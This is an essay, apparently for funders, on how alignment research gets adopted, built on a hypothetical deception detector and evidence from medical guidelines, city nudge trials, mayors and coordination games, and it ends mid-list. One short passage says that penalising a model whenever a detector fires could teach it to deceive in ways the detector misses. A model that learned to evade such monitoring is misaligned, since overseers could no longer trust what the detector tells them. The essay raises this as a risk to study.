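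Correlation raises a project's overall chance of success, but it can make adoption work look better than it is. In the example, the production link has a 0.5 chance, so its headroom seems to be 2, and making it certain should raise the chance of success from 0.41 to 0.82. But suppose a funder or a law made every company keep the detector. The companies that had to be pushed would mostly be the ones whose leaders didn't care, and they would use it badly. Fidelity across all companies would be 0.5, so the chance of success would rise only to 0.50, a gain of a factor of 1.2. The detector project's headroom of 5 at the production link could be overstated for the same reason, because it assumed that fidelity would stay at 0.7 no matter why the company kept the detector.

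A funder might do better to work on the common cause. Raising the chance of committed leadership from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the chance of success from 0.41 to 0.49, nearly as much as making everyone use the detector would. But people outside a company may not be able to change its leaders' commitment.

Correlation has the opposite effect on parallel routes, because two routes that fail together are little better than one. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains how an unlikely shared cause of failure can account for most of the risk. If two independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time. A 2% chance of an event that disables both, such as a power cut, raises that to about 3%.

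AI systems can fail on many of the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. The overlap was smaller when the second agent used a different model, but choosing one from a different company made no clear further difference. A second detector built on the same model as the first may therefore add little protection.

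Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this to safety techniques in general. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three techniques that developers can adopt cheaply shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. Two expensive techniques avoided most of those weaknesses.

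The comparison is theoretical and, as Dung and Mai stress, exploratory. But if it is roughly right, a funder who selects projects for ease of adoption may end up with techniques that add little to what developers already have. In the O-ring model, the adoption link would be stronger but B would be smaller. The outlook is better for the deception detector. A related technique, representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations, was easy to adopt and vulnerable to different conditions.

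A funder who can't tell how strongly the links are correlated can still bound the project's chance of success. Huseby and Dahl show that a system with positively associated parts is at least as reliable as its best single route. It is at most as reliable as the weakest set of parts whose joint failure would block every route, with that set's reliability calculated as if its parts were independent. If the detector's figures are each link's overall chance, the best single route is the regulator's, at 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216. The weakest blocking set is the production decision together with the regulator, at 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. The project's chance is then between 0.22 and 0.52, a wide range, but well above the original chain's 0.06.

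### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusts this whole style of estimate. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance, where Silver's numbers implied 25%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, blames three errors for results like this:

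- People multiply unconditional chances. Even those who know better find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds after seeing the earlier stages succeed.
- They overlook other ways to reach the outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look improbable.

Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), on jefftk.com, Kaufman replied that his estimates had been conditional all along, and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none likely enough to matter. He agreed that conditioning on a run of surprising successes is hard, but pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate what share of visitors will become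 customers, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Listing the steps also helps people avoid the planning fallacy, which is excessive optimism about one's own plans.

Kaufman seems right that the method is sound when people use it carefully, but his business example is a favorable case because a company with thousands of visitors can measure each rate. A funder doesn't have thousands of deception detectors to count, so its estimates for a research project are more like Silver's than a sales team's.

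The fallacy distorts the total more than it distorts comparisons between links. Suppose every estimate for the detector is 10% below the truth. Correcting them all raises V from 0.060 to 0.102, but the headroom at production is still three times the headroom at carrying over, because an error that scales every link equally cancels when we divide one link by another. A funder could therefore doubt the 6% estimate and still have good reason to think that production is the weakest link.

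This defense covers only errors that affect all links alike. A preference for middling numbers pulls low estimates up and high estimates down, so it usually preserves the order of the links but makes the weakest one look stronger than it is. Overlooking a second route is worse, since it can reverse the order, as it did with the regulator.

Splitting the links unevenly can change their order too. If an analyst divided the production decision into four equal steps, say approval by the product, legal, finance and security teams, each would have a chance of about 0.67. The carrying-over step, at 0.6, would then look like the weakest link, although nothing about the company had changed. It is safer to compare groups of steps that a single grant could plausibly improve, however many steps each group contains.

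The choice between a chain and a set of alternatives can bias an estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk"* argues that the report may lead readers to underestimate the risk, because it describes catastrophe as requiring several conditions to hold. Asking what it would take to reach a safe state might produce a higher estimate. A funder could similarly reverse the question for a project by estimating the chance of each way it could fail, then checking whether the result agrees with the product of the probabilities in the chain.

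### Partial success, and harm

A chain also assigns no value to a project that stops partway. A developer that tries the detector in one round of safety tests and then drops it may still have learned something about its model. The detector has a 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432 chance of reaching a trial. If a trial alone delivers a tenth of the full benefit, it adds 0.043 to the project's value and raises the total from 0.060 to 0.104. Headroom at the production link falls from 5 to 3.3. Small benefits early in a chain can matter a lot because the project is much more likely to reach them.

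Partial adoption can also do harm. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering, especially when combined with training, may teach a model to deceive more effectively. A developer who penalized a model whenever a detector went off might get a model that deceives in ways the detector misses. A company might also relax its other safeguards because it trusts a detector it has set up badly.

Neither the O-ring model nor the weakest-link model allows for this, since in both of them improving a link never makes things worse. Suppose careless use of the detector does as much harm as good use prevents. The detector has a 0.086 chance of reaching production, so with fidelity at 0.7 the project's value is 0.086 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.035, a little over half the earlier figure. If fidelity were 0.4, the value would be −0.017, and a grant that doubled the chance of adoption would double the expected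 harm. For a technique like this, a funder should be confident about fidelity before paying anyone to promote it.

### A short test

These questions can help a funder decide whether a chain is a fair model of a particular project.

1. If this link failed, would nearly all the benefit disappear? If a good part would survive, the project has another route or an early payoff, and the estimate should include it.
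2. Are other teams attempting the same thing, so that one success would be enough? If so, estimate the chance that any of them succeeds, and use a chain only for what happens afterwards.
3. Would the later links be just as strong if outside money or a legal requirement had carried the project through the earlier ones? If not, headroom overstates what the funder can gain.
4. Is the product close to a direct guess about the whole project? A large gap may mean that the guess is too hopeful, but it may also mean that some estimates ignored what earlier successes would reveal.
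5. Could careless use be worse than no use? If so, the model needs negative values.

The deception detector does fairly well on the first two questions if no regulator is likely to require it and few other teams are close to a working version. It does worse on the third and fifth, so its headroom of 5 at the production link is probably too high. A mathematical theory of how deception arises during training would fail the first question, because most of its benefit would come through later research that nobody can yet list as links.

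## Where research stalls in medicine and public policy

The success rates in the deception detector example are only illustrations. In medicine, city government and foreign aid, researchers have tracked real findings for years and counted how many people used them.

### The leaky pipe

Glasziou and Haynes (2005), in *The paths from research to improved health outcomes*, wrote about the gap between what doctors know and what they do. Their model of the path from a published study to a healthier patient became known as the leaky pipe. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, list its seven steps:

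1. Awareness: the clinician knows about valid and relevant research.
2. Acceptance: the clinician agrees that it should change current practice.
3. Applicability: the clinician uses the treatment on the patients who stand to gain most and avoids it where it might do harm.
4. Ability: the clinician feels capable of delivering it.
5. Acted on: the clinician remembers to prescribe it.
6. Agreement: the patient accepts the plan.
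7. Adherence: the patient sticks to it.

If each of the seven steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, only 21% of the patients who could benefit will do so (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Making any one step perfect would raise the figure only to 26%. For half the patients to benefit, every step would have to succeed about 91% of the time. A chain can therefore lose most of its value even when no single step is clearly worth fixing first.

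Measured losses are about as large. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of 29 recommendations from clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to treat a condition. It used a shorter, four-step model in which a doctor has to be aware of a guideline, agree with it, adopt it and then adhere to it. Median adherence was 34%, which is what four steps would produce if each succeeded about 76% of the time.

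Recommendations lost followers at every step, but the step with the biggest loss depended on the kind of advice. For drugs, it was between adoption and adherence, so doctors who had decided to follow the advice often didn't do so in practice. In the detector example, this would be a fidelity problem. For advice on managing a patient's condition, the biggest loss came earlier, between awareness and agreement, as many doctors rejected the advice before trying it. Someone who saw only the 34% figure wouldn't know whether to fund reminders or persuasion.

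A study of births in Uganda provides a rare test of whether success rates multiply. *Effectiveness of dissemination strategies of maternal clinical guidelines* describes the study, in which Braddick and colleagues measured how often birth attendants took three steps to prevent dangerous bleeding: giving a drug that makes the womb contract, pulling on the umbilical cord in a controlled way, and waiting before clamping it. Attendants did these 68%, 77% and 62% of the time. If the steps were independent, attendants would take all three in 33% of births, and they did so in 34%. That figure could have been as high as 62% if the failures had been concentrated in the same births. The estimate assuming independence was very close, even though we might expect a careful attendant to take all three steps. But these are parts of one treatment, not stages between research and its use, and decisions by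 different people in an organization may be related in other ways.

### What the medical figures can hide

Doctors can overstate how closely they follow guidelines. In *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital*, 92% of the doctors surveyed in Khartoum knew of the guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% said they used them, but adherence was 38%. *Anaesthesiologists' guideline adherence in pre-operative evaluation* compared doctors' choices before surgery with 9,743 software-generated recommendations based on guidelines. Overall adherence was 47%, ranging from 86% for stress imaging of the heart to zero for cardiac catheterization and two of the blood tests. An AI developer's statement that it uses a safety technique is a self-report, like the 71% in Khartoum, and actual adherence may be lower.

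Asking people what stands in their way has a different weakness, because the barriers they name most often may not be the ones that best explain their behavior. In *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline*, general practitioners most often named patients' behavior as a barrier to following advice on eczema (66%) and least often named disagreement with the advice (7%). Yet adherence was most closely related to barriers of knowledge, attitude and the quality of the guideline, including disagreement with its content. A very common barrier can explain little about adherence because doctors who follow the advice may face it too.

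Data that begin partway through a process can also hide failures at earlier steps. *Effect of core versus enhanced implementation strategies on adherence* describes a program for finding and treating anxiety and depression in cancer patients. The researchers could analyze only patients who had completed at least one screening, so the screening step had a 100% success rate by definition. With basic support, staff carried out triage correctly 88% of the time and made 59% of the referrals they should have made, but they checked whether patients had taken up a referral only 8% of the time. More intensive support raised this last figure to 24%. A company that handled a detector's alarms in the same way would look at most of them but rarely find out what happened next.

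Studies of guidelines begin even later, after experts have decided that the research is good enough to act on. Scott and Glasziou cite an estimate that only 7% of published research is valid, makes a meaningful difference to patients and applies to many of them. If we count from publication, that first step has a headroom of 14, compared with about 3 for everything between the guideline and the doctor's practice. This comparison is unfair to researchers, since many papers aren't meant to change treatment, but it shows that whether research or its adoption looks like the weak link in medicine depends on where we start counting. Doctors also adopt some bad ideas, and Scott and Glasziou say that between 20% and 30% of clinical interventions may be unnecessary or harmful.

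Low adoption isn't inevitable. In *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden*, 76% of respondents reported regularly using a guideline on children's head injuries that had spread without special promotion. A plausible guess is that it spread because it was the only validated guideline in Scandinavia and appeared in the most common national journal and the web tool that doctors used most. The 76% is self-reported, but many deliberate campaigns have achieved less. Scott and Glasziou report that strategies for changing doctors' behavior can raise the share of patients getting recommended care by 6% to 16%. They found little evidence that public scorecards, accreditation or performance pay work when managers impose them alone.

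### Seventy-three trials in 30 cities

The medical studies cover many treatments and measure success in several ways. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) tracked one kind of cheap improvement, the "nudge", in US city governments. These nudges were small changes to messages, such as a simpler letter to people who hadn't paid a traffic fine. The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioral science to public services, helped the cities test them in randomized controlled trials, which assigned people to different versions at random and compared what they did.

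Between 2015 and 2019, 67 departments in 30 cities ran 73 nudge trials. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%. Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department whether it still sent the message and requesting a copy if it did. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used it at any time after the trial.

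The researchers got an answer for all 73 trials, so the results aren't skewed toward cities that were keen to report a success. But the sample leaves out 27 trials that the Behavioural Insights Team began with cities and abandoned because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles before they produced any evidence.

The conditions for adoption were unusually good. The nudges were cheap, the evidence came from each city's own residents, and city staff had helped design the trials. Most legal and political objections had already been raised and dealt with. Even so, cities adopted a nudge after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%.

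| What differed between trials | Adoption rate |
| --- | --- |
| Result | 25% if zero or negative; 25% if positive but not statistically significant; 30% if positive and significant |
| Size of the effect | 17% in the bottom third; 28% in the middle third; 38% in the top third |
| Size of the city | 22% in smaller cities; 32% in larger ones |
| City staff who worked on the trial | 19% if they had all left; 33% if at least one remained |
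| Message | 12% (6 of 52) if the city created it for the trial; 67% (14 of 21) if the city already sent it |

Only the last difference was clearly too large to be due to chance. It was 55 percentage points, five times as large as forecasters had expected, and rose to 60 points when the researchers controlled for the strength of the evidence, the type of nudge, the policy area, the seniority of the staff and other features. Cities did not keep using two new messages, even though each had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

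### Cost, capacity or inertia

The gap was nearly the same for emails and text messages, which cost almost nothing to send. This suggests that printing and postage costs don't explain it, even though an existing letter already has a place in the budget and a new one may not.

The gap might exist because better-run governments both send more messages and make better use of evidence. DellaVigna and colleagues tested this by comparing trials within the same city, and the gap remained. Departments within a city can still differ, so the researchers also looked at the forms on departments' websites and how often those forms were updated. The departments in the study resembled their counterparts in similar cities nearby. This test is weaker, because departments that already sent the message were somewhat more likely to post forms online, though no more likely to change them. A difference in capacity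 could therefore explain some of the gap.

Testing a new message takes more work to set up than testing a change to an existing one, so city officials who agreed to test a new message probably had higher hopes for it, which should have made adoption more likely. This is a reason to doubt that officials believed more strongly in changes to existing messages.

DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that the main cause is organizational inertia. When a department already sends a letter, it has the staff and routine to do so and only has to decide on the wording. A letter created for a trial stops when the trial ends, unless the department decides to keep sending it and someone sets it up again.

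If this is right, cities that failed to adopt a new message should have sent nothing, as opposed to sending a worse version. That is what happened in every case. Evidence should also matter more for existing messages, because there the city only has to choose the wording. Among these, adoption rose from 45% without a statistically significant improvement to 90% with one. Combining the published percentages shows how different the two situations were:

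| | Trials that found a significant improvement | Adopted among those | Headroom of the finding | Headroom of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing messages | 10 of 21 | 9 of 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| New messages | 23 of 52 | 1 of 23 | 2.3 | 23 |
| All | 33 of 73 | 10 of 33 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

For messages that cities already sent, the weaker link was finding something that worked, while for new messages it was overwhelmingly adoption. The overall result that evidence makes little difference averages these two cases. As the O-ring model would predict, a better nudge helped a good deal in a city with a routine for sending it and hardly at all in a city without one.

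The numbers are small, and it is less clear that the size of the effect mattered than that its statistical significance did. Cities also weren't randomly assigned to test old or new messages, so inertia is inferred from the failure of the other explanations and the success of two predictions.

Officials' accounts fit it fairly well. DellaVigna and colleagues asked officials about 25 successful trials that had not led to adoption, and also surveyed 45 officials from other cities. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders last. One official explained that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, so it became a lower priority if their manager didn't expect it. Officials may find it easier to blame their bosses than themselves, but they had no obvious reason to play down the value of better evidence.

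If cities had kept using every nudge with a positive result, the trials would have improved target outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The actual improvement was 0.89 points, so cities missed about two-thirds of the possible gain. They gained 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points with existing messages but only 0.32 of 2.48 with new ones. These estimates assume that the effects would last and that every positive result was real. Some were probably luck, so the missed gain may have been smaller.

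Some trials had influence that the 27% doesn't count. One department stopped sending the text reminders about court hearings that it had tested, but began using similar wording in texts about citations. DellaVigna and colleagues found such broader adoption, which includes cities running their own further trials, in 22% of cases. It was more common after a significant result, but no more common for existing messages than for new ones. The evidence is thin because it relies on what officials happened to mention. Still, a strong finding may be more likely than a weak one to spread in other ways, even when the organization that tested it drops it.

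### Forty-one development projects

Michael Kremer, who proposed the O-ring model, helped found Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within the US Agency for International Development. He and three coauthors followed the 41 innovations that received its grants between 2010 and 2012. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, nine of them, or 22%, reached more than a million people.

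Only five of those nine had good data on their effects: road safety stickers, water treatment dispensers, affordable glasses, digital monitoring of attendance, and software for community health workers. Together they reached over 75 million people. Kremer and his coauthors estimate that by 2019 these five had produced at least $17 in social benefits for every dollar DIV had spent on all 41 projects, counting no benefits from the other 36.

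So a fund can do very well even if most of its projects never reach many people. The share of projects that spread was slightly lower than the adoption rate in the cities. But a pilot that fails costs little, and one that spreads can help tens of millions. In the O-ring formula, a large enough B makes up for a low chance of success. A funder of alignment research might hope for equally lopsided returns, though nobody has counted prevented harms the way Kremer's team could count people with glasses.

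Projects were more likely to spread if they

- cost little per person reached;
- built on established evidence;
- had an academic researcher on the design team to help test and improve them;
- used an existing distribution network, such as a government's;
- worked with local institutions.

The existing networks resemble the cities' existing letters. DellaVigna and colleagues note that projects using existing networks were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build their own. But those projects may also have been cheaper, and with only nine successes it is hard to tell whether networks or cost explains the difference.

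The value of established evidence is probably consistent with the findings from the cities, because the two studies made different comparisons. Every city had a good trial of its own, and the question was whether a better result made adoption more likely. Some DIV projects, however, started with much better evidence than others. A project may need decent evidence to be considered at all, even if further evidence then changes few minds. Researchers may also have chosen to work on the projects that already looked most promising.

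Kremer was assessing a fund he had helped create, although the method seems cautious because it leaves out most of the possible benefits. It is harder to know how far the five successful projects would have spread without DIV's money, because the record shows only where projects ended up.

### When ideas become cheap

AI is now changing some links in the research process much faster than others. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data on how people use Google's Gemini models with a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

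Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, particularly physical experiments and checking. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory than in other parts of research. Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output.

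The survey can't establish this on its own, because it relies on scientists' impressions and comes largely from a company that sells AI. A longer list of untested ideas might also include many that aren't worth testing. But data on actual use also support the survey's conclusion. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Help with these tasks may do little for discovery as a whole if other essential tasks remain slow.

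Because of the backlog, scientists have to choose which ideas to pursue. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that they should weigh an idea's plausibility and cost against how much uncertainty a result would remove. A simulation that settles the direction of a lot of later work may deserve priority even if its immediate result has little value. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

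Alignment researchers run most of their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow or materials to arrive. AI may therefore help them test ideas faster as well as come up with them faster. The work inside a company could then become the slowest step, since its safety staff can try only so many techniques a year.

### How much an AI company resembles a hospital or a city

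A clinical guideline depends on thousands of doctors remembering it with every patient, whereas a detector built into the system that handles users' requests runs automatically. The medical figures are therefore probably too pessimistic about the parts of fidelity that software can handle, and more relevant to the parts that people still do, such as following up on alarms. Partial adoption also has different effects in the two settings. If a third of doctors follow good advice, roughly a third of patients benefit, but if one of a few frontier developers turns down a safety technique, all of that developer's models go without it.

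City departments are a closer match to AI developers. In both, a single organization decides, its managers have other priorities, and the people who ran the trial may not control what happens afterwards. An alignment technique that improves a monitor the developer already runs would be like a better version of an existing letter, while a detector that needs its own staff, budget and procedures would be more like a new letter. If the pattern carries over, a funder should expect the two kinds of project to have very different odds of adoption, even if their findings are equally good.

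These rates may not apply to AI safety. A nudge costs a city almost nothing, whereas a safety technique can slow a model down or make it refuse harmless requests, so a 67% adoption rate could be too optimistic even for an improvement to an existing system. But AI companies often change their software and have more engineers than a city's parking department, so their adoption rate could also be higher.

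Evidence from ordinary companies is sparse. DellaVigna and colleagues list a few studies. In the one with the lowest adoption, none of a US car rental firm's ten sites adopted prices that varied with the age of the car. In the one with the highest, Indian textile plants used 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier. Forecasters surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues expected companies to act on evidence more often than cities do. The researchers suspect that inertia is a problem even at companies that constantly test versions of their online products, because someone has to decide to adopt the best version unless the company's system switches to it automatically.

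Alignment research also differs from the cities' nudge trials at the start of the chain. The cities tested nudges on their own residents, so they had little reason to doubt that the results applied to them. An AI developer who reads about a detector that worked on a smaller model has good reason to doubt that it will work on the developer's own, larger model. If the developer tries the detector and drops it because it fails, a study like the one in the cities would record non-adoption, even though the link that failed was the transfer to frontier models.

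## Experiments on adoption by one decision-maker and by many

The US cities all had results from their own trials, so researchers can't use their record to estimate how often a good idea goes unused because nobody in charge has heard of it. They can estimate this with an experiment in which they tell only a random selection of decision-makers about the idea.

### Telling mayors about reminder letters

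*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with mayors in Brazil, who have considerable personal power over local policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor showed a template for a letter reminding people to pay their taxes and described trials in which such letters had increased payment.

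Of the invited mayors, 38% attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned mayors and tax officials, and reached someone in 81% of the municipalities. In the control group, 32% said they used reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Keener mayors were probably more likely to attend, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because it compares all the invited municipalities with all the others and then scales up the difference to account for the 38% attendance rate.

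The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points. Other results make a real effect more likely. Mayors' and tax officials' answers, analyzed separately, gave nearly the same estimate. The session did not change the use of electronic procurement, which it didn't cover. The session also brought beliefs about the letters closer to what the trials had found, even among tax staff who hadn't attended.

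Lack of awareness kept some of these governments from using reminders, and a short talk was enough to change that. It wasn't the only obstacle, though, because most attending mayors who weren't already using reminders heard good evidence for them and still didn't adopt them. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the control group, about 68% of them weren't using reminders, and the session led roughly 15% of those to start. US cities adopted a similar share of new messages after testing them (12%), though the two figures measure different things.

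Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial. An association that the mayors trusted hosted the session. A costlier policy or a less familiar host might have had less success. The researchers also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

Their companion experiment suggests that the quality of evidence matters to officials, but less than it should. It offered 764 local officials the results of studies on early-childhood programs. On average, the officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a study's results, and they changed their beliefs after seeing them, although about a quarter didn't change them at all. One study had nearly 11 times as many participants as another, so by a standard statistical rule the officials should have given it nearly 11 times as much weight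 relative to their earlier beliefs. They gave it only 1.8 times as much. A researcher who pays for a much larger study to win over a decision-maker may therefore have less influence than they hoped.

Frontier developers employ people who read alignment research and often write it, so someone at the company probably knows about nearly any promising technique. But the manager who decides what runs in production may not. In the deception detector example, if a few meetings raised the detector's chance of staying in production from 0.2 to 0.23, the project's expected impact would grow by 15%, and the meetings would cost a tiny fraction of a research grant.

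That is speculation, because neither this experiment nor the laboratory work below randomly assigned anything to an AI developer. Such a study would be difficult because there are only a few frontier developers, and Hjort and colleagues' main result was borderline even with 1,818 municipalities. Researchers could randomize techniques instead, for example by randomly choosing 20 of 40 published techniques and assigning an engineer to help developers try them. With only 40 techniques, they could reliably detect a difference in adoption only if it were around 40 percentage points or more.

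### A game in which the lowest effort decides

A mayor can benefit from reminder letters whatever the neighboring mayors do, but some safety measures do little good unless every developer takes them. Economists study this problem with the minimum-effort game, a laboratory version of Hirshleifer's weakest-link good. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reported the first test of the game.

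Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will choose. In dollars, a player earns

0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (the player's own choice)

| Player's own choice | Lowest choice is 7 | Lowest choice is 4 | Lowest choice is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone earns the most if all choose 7, and then nobody can gain by choosing a lower number. But if anyone chooses 1, the best response is to choose 1 too. The only obstacle to the best outcome is therefore players' doubt about what the others will choose.

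In larger groups, a player needs more confidence in each of the others to risk a high choice. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 rather than 1 gains $0.60 if all the others choose 7 and loses $0.60 if any of them doesn't, so it pays only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. The player must therefore be more than 50% sure of a single partner, about 84% sure of each of four others, or about 95% sure of each of 14 others. The payoffs follow the weakest-link model, but the player's confidence that all the others will choose 7 is a product of chances, as in the O-ring model.

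Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several studies of the game. By the fifth round, groups of different sizes had ended up far apart:

| Players | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

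It might seem reassuring that there are only a few frontier developers, but groups of three already did far worse than pairs.

Most players in the groups that collapsed were willing to cooperate at first. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) ran the game with groups of nine, and about 80% of players chose 7 in the first round. But in three of the four groups someone chose 1, and the others soon lowered their choices. If nine people each independently have an 80% chance of choosing 7, all nine choose it only 13% of the time.

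### What helps groups do better

Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* reviewed the many experiments that followed and concluded that this kind of failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. The original game was unusually harsh because players couldn't talk or see who had chosen what. Real groups can usually do at least one of these.

Communication helps players coordinate, but not reliably. Blume and Ortmann let players in eight other groups make a non-binding announcement of a number before each round. By the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of these groups, but in none of the four groups that couldn't communicate. This is a lenient standard for success, because one low choice spoils the result, and everyone earned the maximum in only one group. In the two groups that failed by this standard, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number.

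Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, found that groups did better when players gradually committed themselves to what they had announced than with several kinds of non-binding talk. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, found that almost all groups reached the best outcome when players could see all choices in real time. When players saw only their immediate neighbors' choices, they did no better than with no monitoring. A safety agreement under which each developer shows its practices to one trusted partner might therefore achieve little.

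Groups can also start small. Weber began with pairs, who usually settled on 7, and slowly added players until there were 12. In nine groups, newcomers saw the record of earlier rounds. At full size, three of these groups were still at 7, three had fallen to 1, and three were in between. The three groups whose newcomers didn't see the record had all fallen to 1 by the time they had eight players. So two careful developers might do well to agree on a standard first, keep a public record of following it, and then invite others to join. But the other frontier developers already exist, and Weber points out that the experiment doesn't show how to fix a large group that is already doing badly.

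Letting players choose their partners had the largest effect. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011), two players interacted only if both agreed to, and each player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among that player's partners. Nine of ten groups of eight reached full effort within ten rounds, and groups of 24 also succeeded. Players excluded those who made less effort, and more than 70% of the time the excluded player then tried harder. This remedy carries over only partly to AI, because dropping a careless partner protects a player in the game, but a developer that refuses to deal with a careless rival could still suffer from a catastrophe the rival causes. Exclusion might still push the rival to take more care if customers, suppliers of computing power or governments took part.

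Finally, effort can become cheaper. When van Huyck and colleagues made it free to choose a higher number than the rest of the group, players quickly moved to 7, but according to Devetag and Ortmann they fell back once the cost returned. Under the payoff formula, a player needs to be at least b/a sure that everyone else will choose 7, where b is the cost of a unit of effort and a is the gain when the group's minimum rises by one. In a group of five, lowering that ratio from the original game's half to a tenth would mean a player needed to be only 56% sure of each of the others, instead of 84%. Research that makes a safety measure cheaper can therefore help get it adopted, even among developers who don't trust one another much.

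### When the least careful developer decides the outcome

The minimum-effort game best describes measures against an attacker who can choose the easiest target. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A thief needs to steal only one model, so better security at the best-guarded developer protects nobody until the worst-guarded developer catches up. For this kind of measure, a funder should care most about whether the last developer adopts it.

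Accidents depend less heavily on the weakest developer, because nobody is singling that developer out. Suppose four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has an independent 10% chance. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 83%. Reducing the fifth developer's risk to 2% would raise it to 90%, and so would making the other four perfectly safe. Improving the least careful developer therefore helps far more than improving any other single developer, but care taken by the others still reduces the risk, whereas in the game it would be wasted. A developer that doubts its rivals will be careful still has a reason to take precautions itself.

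Other measures don't fit the game at all. If a model's failures hurt only its own users, each developer that adopts a safeguard does some good whatever the others do. If one developer is so far ahead that its systems decide what happens, perhaps because they can contain everyone else's failures, only that developer's care matters. A funder then needs just one developer to adopt the technique, but has to guess which one will be that far ahead.

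The game also leaves out competition. All its players gain when the lowest effort rises, but a developer might gain an advantage if its rivals slowed down to test their models and it didn't. Agranov's *Communication in Games* surveys experiments in which talking beforehand worked very well when both players gained from coordinating, but did much less when only one did. Promises between rival developers may therefore be less effective than those in Blume and Ortmann's laboratory.

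### Can uneven adoption make things worse?

In the minimum-effort game, one player's extra effort is at worst wasted. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in AI it could do harm by raising "P(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
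2. Cautious developers make slower progress than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for regulation, cautious developers will adopt more new safety measures than reckless ones.

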